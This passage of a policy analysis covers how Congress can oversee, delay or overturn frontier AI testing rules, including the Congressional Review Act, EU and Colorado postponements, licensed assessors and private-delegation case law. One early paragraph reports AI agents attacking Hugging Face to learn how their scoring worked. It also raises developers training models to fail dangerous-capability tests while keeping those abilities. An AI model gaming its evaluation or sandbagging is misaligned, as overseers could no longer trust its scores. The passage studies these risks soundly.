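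Classified material is also harder for Congress to examine. The FRONTIER Act would allow a classified annex to any notice about an emergency order, and President Trump's June 2026 order provides for a classified process to test cyber capabilities. Members can read classified documents in secure rooms, but their staff need clearances and nobody can discuss the contents in public. A committee might conclude that a threshold is badly chosen but be unable to explain why to voters or most outside experts. The President can also claim executive privilege, which protects some confidential advice, over White House documents.

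Evaluators also have good reason to keep test questions from Congress. If the exact tasks became public, they could end up in later models' training data. A model might then solve them from memory, and its score would overstate its general skill. In tests for dangerous capabilities, where developers prefer a low score, the greater worry is that a score will understate what the model can do. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them while leaving its ability to carry out similar attacks intact.

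Models can look for this information too. METR's researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how their scoring system worked, rather than to steal answers. A copy of the scoring software on a poorly protected congressional server would be a risk.

A committee can judge a test without seeing the live questions. It can ask how many tasks there are, who wrote them, how many attempts a model gets, and whether evaluators switched off its safeguards. It can also read tasks that evaluators no longer use, or commission an independent expert to inspect the full set in confidence.

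The expert's terms of access then matter. In the OpenAI case, METR didn't accept payment for its work, but Hawley complained that the researchers couldn't query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. A committee that relies on a similar review should at least ask who set its scope and what the reviewers asked for but didn't get.

### Ways to postpone a standard

The simplest form of delay is a statute that moves the starting date. Both chambers of Congress must pass it, and the President must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. Until the new date, developers follow whatever law already applies. The statute is of little use unless it passes before the original date, and by then companies may have spent months preparing for duties that are postponed. By contrast, the 60-day wait for major rules under the Congressional Review Act needs no vote.

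An appropriations rider forbids an agency to spend money for a stated purpose. Congress and the President must still agree to it, but it is part of a spending bill that a President may be reluctant to veto. A rider normally lasts for one budget year, though Congress can renew it, and it leaves the underlying duty in place. In late 2011, Congress barred the Energy Department from spending money to enforce new efficiency standards for ordinary light bulbs, and it repeated the ban in later years. The standards remained law, so a manufacturer that ignored them risked enforcement if Congress restored the funding.

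If the FRONTIER Act became law, Congress could pass a rider barring the Commerce Department from spending money on it. Large developers would still have to publish a safety framework and get a yearly audit, because the Act itself imposes those duties. State attorneys general who had already joined the enforcement scheme could still sue developers that didn't comply. But the department couldn't license any IVOs, so the independent assessments might never start.

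Under the bill, a very large developer's duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work, or 90 days after the developer becomes very large, whichever is later. Tying the duty to licensing is sensible, since developers need a licensed IVO to hire, but the bill sets no final date by which the duty must begin. If the Under Secretary found every applicant inadequate, or was slow to decide, the duty would be delayed indefinitely without a vote in Congress. Large and very large developers would still need their frameworks and ordinary audits in the meantime, but those audits check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough.

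A moratorium can temporarily suspend either the enforcement of a standard or the work that the standard would govern, depending on its wording. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would suspend the work itself by pausing advanced AI development. Crowell & Moring described the pause as lasting until a federal agency exists to protect the public, while the Associated Press report in Business Standard described it as lasting until a federal regulator has established safety rules. These two endpoints could be years apart, because a new agency needs time to hire staff and write rules.

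An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, would prohibit the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress enacts legislation on several subjects, including federal review and approval of AI products before release. Developers could keep training models in existing data centres. The bill had gone no further than introduction by 3 August, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). Developers can usually carry on without a testing standard when Congress postpones it, but under both bills' moratoriums they would have to hold back until the government acted. This would give companies a strong reason to want safety legislation passed quickly, but also a reason to want it weak.

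Any of these delays can be attached to a must-pass bill, such as the yearly defence authorisation. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its 2027 version by 219 to 206 on 22 July 2026, with a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department's own systems. The programme would cover problems that arise in testing as well as in use. By 1 December, members of both parties were trying to add export controls on AI chips to the final bill. A postponement could be added in the same way, with little separate debate.

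### The European Union's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk and requires providers to manage risks, keep records and arrange for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had to agree to a proposal from the European Commission. They had to finish before 2 August 2026, or the original duties would have begun.

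Late technical standards were a large part of the reason. The Act describes the duties in broad terms, and European standards bodies were supposed to supply the detail in harmonised standards. The Commission requested these in 2023, but the standards bodies missed the spring 2025 deadline. Companies could have complied without the standards, but they would not have had the presumption of compliance, and each would have had to work out for itself what counted as adequate testing or accuracy.

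The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that adequate standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the Council turned those latest dates into fixed ones. Companies can plan more easily around a fixed date, and the Commission can't bring the rules forward. But if the standards are late again, the rules will start anyway unless the legislators pass another delay. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, sets a condition but no latest date, so its IVO duty might never start.

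Because of the delay, people who apply for jobs or loans wait longer for the AI Act's protections, and companies that prepared on time gain little from having done so. High-risk systems are still subject to other laws in the meantime, including EU rules on data protection and discrimination, and to the Act's bans on certain practices.

The delay to the high-risk duties doesn't let frontier developers postpone their model evaluations, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models are separate and keep their original dates. Providers of new models with systemic risk have had to evaluate them since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties a year later.

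### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado also postponed an AI law, though it covered how organisations use AI rather than how frontier models are tested. The state's 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. Organisations using these systems would have to assess their effects, and developers would have to supply the information needed to do so. These requirements were due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

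In August 2025, lawmakers met in a special session and tried to rewrite the Act, but they couldn't agree on its substance. Instead, they passed a short law, SB 25B-004, which Governor Jared Polis signed, moving the Act's starting date to 30 June 2026. Until then, companies had none of the Act's special duties, although ordinary discrimination law still applied.

The postponement gave legislators another chance to amend the Act in their 2026 regular session. The 2024 text remained the default, so its supporters could keep it by blocking every rewrite, while its critics needed a majority to change it. June 2026 has now passed, and which duties apply today depends on what the 2026 session enacted and on any court order affecting enforcement.

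## Overturning a United States federal rule by joint resolution

Congress can cancel a federal rule, rather than only postpone it, through a joint resolution of disapproval under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). The resolution has the same force as a statute once the President signs it.

### The procedure

When an agency submits a rule to Congress and GAO, it includes a proposed effective date and states whether the rule is major. If the rule is major, GAO must issue a procedural report within 15 days. GAO doesn't assess the substance of a rule, so for an AI assessment rule it could confirm that the agency had estimated the costs, but not that the test measured anything useful.

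The 60-day wait for a major rule starts when Congress receives the rule or the Federal Register publishes it, whichever is later. If Congress passes a disapproval and the President vetoes it, the delay can continue until either chamber fails to override the veto or 30 session days pass. According to Hart-Curran, two appeals courts have held that the delay affects only when the agency may enforce a rule, not its formal effective date.

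Section 801(c) of the Act lets the President waive the delay by executive order on any of four grounds: an imminent threat to health or safety or another emergency, criminal law enforcement, national security, or a statute implementing a trade agreement. This power is separate from the good-cause exception that agencies can claim. A rule requiring cyberattack tests could easily fit the national-security ground. But a waiver wouldn't shorten the time Congress has to overturn the rule.

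Members of either chamber have 60 calendar days to introduce a resolution, not counting long recesses. The Act fixes the resolution's wording, which names the rule and declares that it has no force or effect. Members can't amend the resolution to remove one threshold from an AI test while keeping the reporting duties, so they must accept or reject the whole rule.

The Senate committee that receives a resolution has 20 days to consider it. After that, 30 senators can sign a petition to take it out of committee. A simple majority can then bring it to the floor and, after at most ten hours of debate, pass it. These fast-track rules apply for 60 days of Senate session. The House has no equivalent, so its majority leaders largely decide whether a resolution gets a vote. Thirty senators can therefore force their colleagues to take a position on a rule, but they can't get the resolution through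 the House.

If a resolution fails, the rule stands. Section 801(g) forbids courts and agencies to infer congressional intent from the failure, so an agency couldn't cite a defeated resolution as proof that Congress approved of its test.

The Act's "lookback" provision prevents an administration from avoiding review by submitting rules just before Congress goes home for the year. If Congress receives a rule with fewer than 60 working days left in either chamber's session, it gets a second full review period, starting on the 15th working day of the following year's session. The lookback applies every year, but it matters most after an election changes who controls Congress or the White House.

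### A calendar for an AI assessment rule

The 2025 lookback period began on 19 August, according to an unofficial estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning...* (2026). At least one chamber therefore took four and a half months, until 3 January 2026, to reach 60 working days.

Suppose a law had required an agency to issue an AI assessment rule within 180 days. The table shows what would have happened to a major rule if the law had been signed on either of two dates, assuming the agency met its deadline and Congress received the rule the day it was published.

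| Step | Law signed 15 February 2025 | Law signed 1 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency issues and submits the rule | 14 August 2025 | 28 August 2025 |
| Earliest normal effective date | 13 October 2025 | 27 October 2025 |
| Second review period in 2026 | No | Yes |
| Last chance to introduce a resolution | Autumn 2025 | Late March 2026 |
| Senate fast track ends | By 3 January 2026 | Late May 2026 |

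Signing the law two weeks later would have kept the rule open to fast-track disapproval for almost five more months. Developers would have had to comply from late October, even though Congress could still have canceled the rule until the following May.

The timing would matter more in a presidential election year. In 2024 the lookback period began on 16 August, according to American Action Forum (2025), a centre-right policy institute that tracks disapproval resolutions. If it begins on the same date in 2028, a law with a 180-day deadline would have to be signed by about 18 February for the agency to finish in time. The Congress and President elected that November could overturn a rule submitted after the period began. The same calculation would apply to the Under Secretary's 180-day deadline in the FRONTIER Act if Congress passed that bill in an election year.

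A rule can remain open to disapproval for longer if Congress receives it late. The Federal Trade Commission published a rule on subscription renewals in November 2024, but Congress didn't receive it until March 2025. Members could therefore introduce resolutions against it after the usual period for late 2024 rules had closed.

### What a disapproval does

Section 801(f) treats a disapproved rule as though it had never taken effect. A developer that had paid a fine for skipping a required AI test could therefore argue that the fine no longer had a legal basis, although the Act doesn't address refunds. Disapproval couldn't restore the money a company had already spent on testing or the months it had held back a model.

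When Congress disapproves a rule that amended an older one, the older version returns. In June 2021 Congress cancelled a 2020 Environmental Protection Agency rule that had removed federal limits on methane from oil and gas operations, which restored the earlier limits. Congress could restore a stricter AI test by cancelling a revision that weakened it. But the restored test might be out of date, with tasks that were already in newer models' training data.

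A disapproval cancels the rule but leaves in place the law that authorizes it. If Congress cancelled the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for risk frameworks, the FRONTIER Act would still require developers to have frameworks and the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements. Section 803 of the CRA would extend the Under Secretary's deadline to one year after the disapproval.

Congress can cancel a rule but leave in place the law that requires an agency to issue one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make oil, gas and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. Congress cancelled the SEC's rule in February 2017 but didn't repeal the requirement, and in December 2020 the SEC issued a new version that let companies report in less detail. Congress can avoid this by changing the underlying law as well. In 2025 it cancelled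 a rule implementing a charge on methane emissions, then passed a law postponing the charge until 2034.

Courts have little power to review a disapproval, because Section 805 covers the actions of Congress as well as those of agencies. The Ninth Circuit appeals court applied it in 2019 to a challenge against the disapproval of a rule on hunting in Alaskan wildlife refuges. The challengers argued that the agency had put the rule into effect before submitting it, which would have made the disapproval invalid. The court held that it couldn't consider this claim.

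The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have both held that section 805 doesn't prevent them from deciding whether the CRA is constitutional, and both upheld the Act. A developer or advocacy group trying to save an AI test would need a constitutional argument, because showing a procedural mistake would probably not be enough.

### Rewriting a test after a disapproval

An agency can't reissue a disapproved rule in "substantially the same form", or issue a new rule that is substantially the same, unless a later law specifically authorises it. The Act doesn't define the phrase. Heritage Foundation (2024) and GAO both paraphrase it as "substantially similar", which makes the restriction sound broader than it is, since two tests can be similar without being substantially the same.

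For years agencies interpreted the phrase themselves, and Congress could disapprove a replacement rule if it disagreed. In 2017, Congress cancelled a Labor Department rule on when states could drug-test people applying for unemployment benefits. The department issued a replacement in 2019, arguing that it gave states more flexibility, and Congress left the new rule in place.

In August 2025, in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*, the Sixth Circuit appeals court became the first to decide whether a new rule was substantially the same as a disapproved one. Congress had disapproved a broad set of Federal Communications Commission privacy rules for telecommunications companies in 2017, including a section on telling customers about data breaches. In 2024 the commission issued a narrower rule that dealt only with breaches.

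The court first held that section 805 didn't prevent it from hearing the case, because the commission had issued the new rule under its own powers rather than under the CRA. The majority then compared the entire old rule with the entire new one and found that they differed greatly in scope. It reasoned that if the bar covered every part of a disapproved rule, an agency might be unable to reuse even a harmless definition. The majority also found that the breach sections differed in substance. The new rule covered relay services for people with hearing or speech impairments, gave companies more freedom in how they notified customers, and excluded some accidental access to data.

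The dissenting judge would have compared only the two breach sections. The definition of a rule includes "the whole or a part" of an agency statement, so in the judge's view Congress had disapproved every part of the 2016 rule. The judge considered the changes technical and warned that agencies could evade a disapproval with minor edits.

The majority reads the words "a new rule" more naturally, but its reading creates the loophole the dissent warned about. An agency could split a disapproved rule into several smaller ones and argue that each differed from the original. Hart-Curran reports that the decision might not survive. The challengers asked the full court to rehear the case, and the commission then obtained a pause to review its 2024 rule. If it changes the rule, the case could become moot and the court could vacate the decision.

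The problem is harder for an AI test suite because evaluators have to change it often, replacing leaked tasks, adding harder ones as models improve, and adjusting the scoring. Suppose Congress cancelled a rule that required tests of cyberattack, biological-weapons and loss-of-control risks. The table applies the two opinions to four possible replacements. Its conclusions are inferences, because no court has applied the phrase to a technical test.

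| Replacement rule | Majority's approach | Dissent's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same three tests and thresholds, with new tasks | Probably barred | Probably barred |
| Cyberattack test alone, otherwise unchanged | Probably allowed | Probably barred |
| Same three risks, but developers choose the tasks and a different threshold applies | Probably allowed | Uncertain |
| Test of a risk that the old rule didn't cover | Allowed | Allowed |

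The first row matters most for a test suite that changes every few months. If the new tasks measured the same ability and the same score triggered the same duties, companies would face essentially the same rule, even if the agency had replaced every question. The agency would have a better case if the new tasks measured something different, such as whether a model can attack a defended network rather than an undefended one.

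Shortly after the CRA became law, Representative Henry Hyde placed a statement in the Congressional Record suggesting another approach, in which the agency's options depend on how much discretion the underlying law gives it. A law that told an agency to "assess catastrophic risk" would leave room for many different tests, but one that specified the tasks and the passing score might leave no room for a rule that differed enough from the cancelled one. Courts haven't relied on Hyde's statement, and one found it unpersuasive.

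Members can explain in debate what they dislike about a test, but the resolution's wording is fixed and includes no reasons. An agency revising the test might therefore remove the cyberattack tasks when most members had objected to the cost of outside auditors. If a committee wants a better test rather than no test, it could publish its reasons, or Congress could pass a law authorising a replacement.

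Frequent revisions would also complicate the timetable. If an agency issued each revision as a separate rule every three months, Congress would almost always have at least one version open to fast-track disapproval. Congress might disapprove version 3 after version 4 had replaced it. The Act doesn't make clear whether version 4 would survive, because the agency would have issued it before the disapproval. An agency could put the general duty to test in one rule and the changing tasks in another, so that Congress could reject a set of tasks without cancelling the duty.

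### The ergonomics rule of 2001

The first disapproval under the CRA shows how long its effects can last. In the 1990s the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to reduce injuries from repetitive work and heavy lifting, such as back strain and carpal tunnel syndrome. Business groups argued that the science was weak and the cost would be enormous.

At first, Congress used appropriations riders to block an ergonomics standard. Spending laws for fiscal years 1995, 1996 and 1998 barred OSHA from issuing one. OSHA resumed work when no ban was in force and proposed a standard in November 1999. Both chambers voted for another rider in 2000, but President Clinton opposed it and the final spending law left it out.

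OSHA published the final standard on 14 November 2000, a week after the presidential election. It would have required employers to inform workers about these injuries. If a worker reported one that met certain criteria, the employer would also have had to analyse the job, fix the hazard and protect the worker's pay. OSHA estimated that the standard would cost employers $4.5 billion a year, and opponents' estimates were many times higher.

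The standard took effect on 16 January 2001, four days before George W. Bush became President, although most of its duties weren't due to start until October. Opponents had spent years renewing temporary bans, and on 6 March the Senate voted 56 to 44 to cancel the standard, with six Democrats joining every Republican. The House agreed the next day by 223 to 206, and Bush signed the resolution on 20 March.

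Labor Secretary Elaine Chao had told senators that she would pursue a comprehensive approach to ergonomics, which might include a new rule. In April 2002 the department instead announced a plan based on voluntary guidelines, research and advice to employers. OSHA published guidelines for nursing homes, grocery stores and poultry plants. It could still penalise employers for breaching their general legal duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognised hazards, but it had to prove its case one workplace at a time.

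OSHA has never issued another general ergonomics standard. In 2010, under President Obama, it proposed that employers record ergonomic injuries in a separate column of their injury logs, but it withdrew the proposal the following year to consult small businesses. The Bush administration had preferred voluntary measures, and the subject remained politically difficult. But the CRA's bar on reissuing a rule also played a part, because the 2000 standard was so broad that officials couldn't be sure what they were still allowed to write. Under the Sixth Circuit majority's reasoning, OSHA could perhaps have issued a narrower rule, such as one for warehouses.

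If Congress overturned a broad AI assessment rule, the agency might likewise fall back on voluntary guidelines because it didn't know which tests it could still require.

### When Congress uses the power

The ergonomics standard was the only rule that Congress cancelled under the CRA before 2017. Congress then cancelled 16 rules in 2017–18, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025, more than in the previous 28 years combined. American Action Forum's tracker listed one more signed resolution by 7 June 2026.

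Each wave came after a President had replaced one from the other party and his own party held a majority in both chambers. Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own administration's rules, but a new President often wants to cancel his predecessor's, and the lookback period gives him the chance. Ballotpedia's *Uses of the Congressional Review Act during the Trump administrations* counts 14 signings in the first four months of 2017. Of the 42 rules on GAO's list through 2025, 41 came from agencies under a previous President of the other party. The exception was a July 2017 rule on consumer arbitration from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an independent agency whose director was still an Obama appointee.

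When the President opposes a resolution, it usually fails. Obama vetoed five, Trump one in his first term and Biden 11, and Congress overrode none of those vetoes. Many more resolutions never reach the President. Members introduced 23 in the 2021–22 Congress, according to American Action Forum's *CRA Tracker*, and three became law. In the 2025–26 Congress, under Trump, members had introduced 70 by January 2026, and 22 had become law.

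The 2026 signing further extended the Act to documents that agencies hadn't written as rules. It cancelled a January 2023 order that had protected about 225,000 acres of national forest in Minnesota from new mining leases for 20 years. The Interior Department hadn't originally treated the order as a rule, and GAO had issued no opinion on it.

Treating an old document as a rule can also cast doubt on others like it. After Congress cancelled several land management plans in 2025, conservation groups asked the Interior Department whether its other plans were legally in force, since the department hadn't submitted those either. If GAO decided one final CAISI guideline was a rule, developers and contractors might raise the same question about every guideline CAISI hadn't submitted.

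### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but President Trump remains in office until January 2029. By early December, Democrats had 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three races undecided. Minnesota officials expected to certify a recount on 8 December, and Louisiana would hold two runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44.

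| Action, if every member votes | House votes needed | Republicans needed in the House | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a CRA disapproval | 218 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| Pass an ordinary bill despite a filibuster | 218 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 290 | 28 to 31 | 67 | 11 |

These figures assume that every Democrat votes in favour. A united party could pass a disapproval without Republican votes, and in the House it could lose at least 41 of its own members and still succeed. But overriding a veto would require the votes of roughly one in six House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators. If Trump wanted to keep a rule, avoiding the filibuster would mean only that Democrats didn't need four Republican votes to pass the disapproval in the Senate. They would still need 11 to override his veto.

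Democrats could still use resolutions to pressure the administration. A vote would force Republicans to defend a weak AI test in public, and a large bipartisan majority might persuade an agency to revise it. The minority has already tried this. American Action Forum's tracker lists dozens of resolutions introduced against the Trump administration's own rules, including one on immigration appeals. The White House's *Statements of Administration Policy* (2026) lists a formal statement on that resolution.

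If Trump wanted to remove a rule, his agencies could usually repeal it without Congress. Congressional disapproval would be quicker and would make it harder for a later administration to restore the rule, but a Democratic Congress would have little reason to help him overturn an AI safety standard. A binding federal AI test issued in 2027 would therefore probably not be overturned under the CRA until at least January 2029, unless both parties opposed it.

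### Resolutions on AI rules

No resolution on the American Action Forum tracker as of 7 June 2026 targeted an AI testing standard, which is unsurprising because no binding federal standard existed. The tracker also listed none against the AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports. The Biden administration issued that rule late enough that the new Republican Congress could have cancelled it under the fast track, but the Commerce Department decided not to enforce it. One possible reason for not using a resolution is that a disapproval could have stopped the department from issuing a similar licensing rule of its own.

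The tracker also listed no resolution against that decision, which GAO had classed as a rule. The review period had started only on 18 May, so members still had time to introduce one in June and July. If the 2026 lookback period began in mid-August, as in the two previous years, the new Congress won't get another fast-track period for the decision. The new Congress may get one for an interim rule that Commerce issued on 16 November to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Democrats have been pressing for stricter chip controls, so they seem unlikely to cancel the rule.

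Eight resolutions have dealt with subjects closer to AI. Six targeted a 2024 rule on quality control for automated valuation models, the software that mortgage lenders use to estimate house prices. Six agencies had issued the rule jointly, and members introduced a separate resolution for each agency. Overturning an AI standard that several agencies issued together could also require a separate resolution for each. The other two resolutions opposed a Medicare trial that uses technology, including AI, to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. None of the eight had passed either chamber by 7 June.

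Congress has also used the CRA on technical requirements for other products. In May 2025 it cancelled an Energy Department rule on how manufacturers certify that appliances meet efficiency standards. The rule's estimated total cost was only $0.6 million, so even a modest AI reporting rule could attract a disapproval.

The same month, the Senate passed a resolution to cancel safety standards for the fuel systems of hydrogen vehicles, both in normal driving and in crashes. Senators also used votes on the resolution to settle procedural disputes about the CRA just before they voted on the California waivers. The House had not passed the resolution by June 2026, so the standards remained in place.

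The Defense Department's cybersecurity certification programme, which requires some contractors to pass an assessment by an accredited outside organisation, is the closest parallel to a system of licensed AI assessors. The tracker lists the cost of the October 2024 rule that set up the programme as about $42 billion, one of its highest figures. A House member introduced a resolution against the rule in 2025, but it had gone no further by June 2026, even though Republicans controlled both chambers and the Biden administration had issued the rule.

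## Reaching standards written or applied by private bodies

A resolution of disapproval can cancel an agency's rule, but not a test method that a standards body or auditing firm has published. A private standard has no legal force of its own for Congress to remove. If something else, such as a regulation or a licence, requires companies to follow the standard, a legislature has to change that requirement. If companies follow the standard by choice, Congress can examine it or pass a law that requires something different.

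### Rules that name a private standard

A law or regulation can give a private document legal force by naming it, a practice called incorporation by reference. Federal agencies do this often, partly because a 1995 statute requires them to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical.

Suppose an invented body, the Model Testing Council, publishes a standard called MT-7. The 2027 edition contains 50 cyberattack tasks and gives a model 20 attempts at each. A model that completes at least 25 of the tasks counts as dangerous. An agency then requires large developers to test their models under MT-7 and to hold back any model that counts as dangerous.

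In 2029 the council cuts the number of attempts to ten to save money and leaves the threshold alone. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of completing a given task in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so it would complete about 32 tasks and count as dangerous. With ten attempts the chance drops to about 40%, so the same model would complete about 20 tasks and pass. The council has therefore loosened the safety policy by changing what looks like a technical detail.

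The wording of the agency's rule determines whether developers can use the looser test, which requires ten attempts instead of 20. If the rule names "MT-7, 2027 edition", developers must keep making 20 attempts until the agency adopts the new edition through a new rule, which Congress can disapprove. If the rule names "MT-7, as amended", the ten-attempt version becomes law as soon as the council publishes it. Congress then has no new agency rule to disapprove, and the fast-track period for the original rule has probably closed. Congress would need to pass an ordinary statute to restore the 20 attempts.

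Federal agencies that cite a private standard in a rule generally have to name a fixed edition, because the Office of the Federal Register approves only one edition at a time. The rule can therefore become outdated. Some workplace safety rules still cite private standards from the 1960s and 1970s, and an AI test could be out of date within a year. Congress can still write a statute that refers to whichever edition is current. At the state level, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as passed, referred to the "latest version" of a risk management framework from NIST, though NIST is a government body, not a private one.

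Congress took a middle course for toys in a 2008 law that made a private safety standard binding. When the standards body, ASTM International, notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission of a revision, the new version becomes law after 180 days unless the commission finds within 90 days that it doesn't improve safety. ASTM therefore controls the content by default, but a public agency can stop a bad revision. A similar clause would suit AI tests better than either simpler wording, provided the agency had enough evaluators to check a revision in 90 days.

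Cancelling the agency's rule would end the legal duty to use MT-7, but the standard would stay in print. Insurers and large customers could go on demanding it.

### Licensed assessors under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would have the government license IVOs, each with its own benchmarks and methods, instead of naming a test. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an applicant would also have to explain in its plan how it would keep those methods up to date and prescribe fixes for any weakness it found. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

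A licensed IVO would report on its client at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether this was enough. The developer would send that opinion to the Under Secretary with a summary of the findings. But the bill doesn't expressly require a developer to carry out the recommendations. It calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though it is unclear whether this phrase refers to developers or IVOs.

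The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on grounds that include obsolete methods, a misleading plan, a loss of independence and the failure of models the IVO had verified. An IVO could keep its licence after such a failure if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. But the duty to revoke applies only if the Under Secretary makes a finding, and the bill sets no timetable for checking whether an IVO's methods still work.

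An IVO would probably control the content of its test between those two decisions. The licensing provisions don't require fresh approval each time an IVO changes a benchmark, although the Under Secretary could add this requirement by regulation. Otherwise, the licence would work much like a rule that names MT-7 "as amended". Lawsuits would put little pressure on a licensed IVO, because the bill makes it immune from claims over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

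| Stage | Who decides | What Congress could do |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of acceptable risk | Congress | Tighten the definition, or specify some tests in the Act |
| Licensing rules and minimum requirements for assessments | Under Secretary | Disapprove the rules under the Congressional Review Act, or replace them by statute |
| Approval of an IVO's plan | Under Secretary | Question the decision or commission a study (a licence probably isn't a rule) |
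| Change to an IVO's benchmarks | IVO, unless regulations require approval | Ask for the new methods, and press the Under Secretary to review them |
| Assessment of a developer | IVO | Seek the full report, and hold a hearing on the findings |
| Revocation | Under Secretary | Ask why an outdated IVO still has a licence, or amend the grounds for revocation |

Congress can use the fast-track vote only on the licensing rules and minimum requirements. Cancelling them would affect every IVO, so it would be a clumsy way to deal with a single IVO that used a poor benchmark. IVOs could also apply different tests, and some developers might look for a lenient IVO, since they choose their own. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring a common set of core tests.

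Congress could also avoid private assessors altogether. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that, with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Her argument concerns OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act because both rely on private assessors. If a government office set the required tests by regulation, Congress could disapprove them directly. The office would still need staff, technical methods and access to the models.

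### How much power a private body can hold

When Congress gives rulemaking power to an agency, courts ask whether the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide and limit the agency's choices. The test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* notes that the Supreme Court rarely rules against a delegation to an agency. The Court has used the test to strike down statutes only in 1935, and it has accepted instructions as loose as regulating "in the public interest". Under this test, the FRONTIER Act's definitions of catastrophic risk and acceptable mitigation would probably give the Under Secretary enough guidance.

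Courts are more suspicious when a private body exercises the power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that some companies were regulating others whose interests might conflict with theirs. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of producers proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

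A 2008 law required Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to write performance standards jointly with a federal agency. The standards affected the freight railways whose tracks Amtrak uses. If Amtrak and the agency couldn't agree, an arbitrator could decide. A federal appeals court in Washington treated Amtrak as a private company and struck down the arrangement in 2013. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose, but the appeals court still objected to a self-interested company regulating its competitors. It resolved the case in 2018 by removing the arbitration clause, so Amtrak could no longer impose a standard over the agency's objection.

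In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a private company that helped the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a fund for telephone and internet access. The company calculated the financial projections the commission used to set each carrier's contribution. According to Judge Duncan's summary in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Court accepted this arrangement because the commission appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise its projections before they took effect. The company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". The Court also found that Congress had given the commission an intelligible principle to follow.

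Choosing an AI benchmark involves more judgement than that. An IVO that decides how many successful cyberattacks make a model too risky is making policy, so the Under Secretary's review would have to cover the threshold as well as the IVO's calculations.

### The horseracing authority

In the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, Congress created a private regulator with much wider powers. The Act replaced differing state rules with national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety for thoroughbreds. A private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, writes the rules and sends them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which publishes them for comment and has 60 days to decide whether to approve them.

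Under the original Act, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act and with rules it had already approved, even if it disagreed with the policy. When commenters objected to a rule about which horseshoes could be used in races, the FTC told them it had no power to question the views of the Authority, a private body. In November 2022, the Fifth Circuit appeals court held that this arrangement was unconstitutional because the Authority had more control over the rules than the FTC did.

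Congress responded the next month with a short amendment in a spending law. The amendment gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, borrowing from the law under which the SEC supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator of stockbrokers. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have upheld it.

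The challengers then turned to enforcement. The Authority and its contractor can investigate people in racing, demand records, conduct searches and impose fines, all without asking the FTC first. The Authority can also sue for an injunction. By June 2026 its website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. An administrative judge and then the FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but the penalty applies in the meantime unless one of them suspends it. In one case Duncan describes, investigators searched a vet's trailer and found two buckets of a newly banned substance that he had forgotten to remove. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. The administrative judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to review it.

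The Fifth Circuit struck down these enforcement powers in 2024. Judge Duncan compared the arrangement to a city letting private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines later. The Sixth Circuit, which includes Kentucky and Ohio, had upheld the same powers in 2023. It reasoned that the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to control the Authority's enforcement, for example by restricting searches. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency can't use a rule to take over tasks Congress assigned to someone else.

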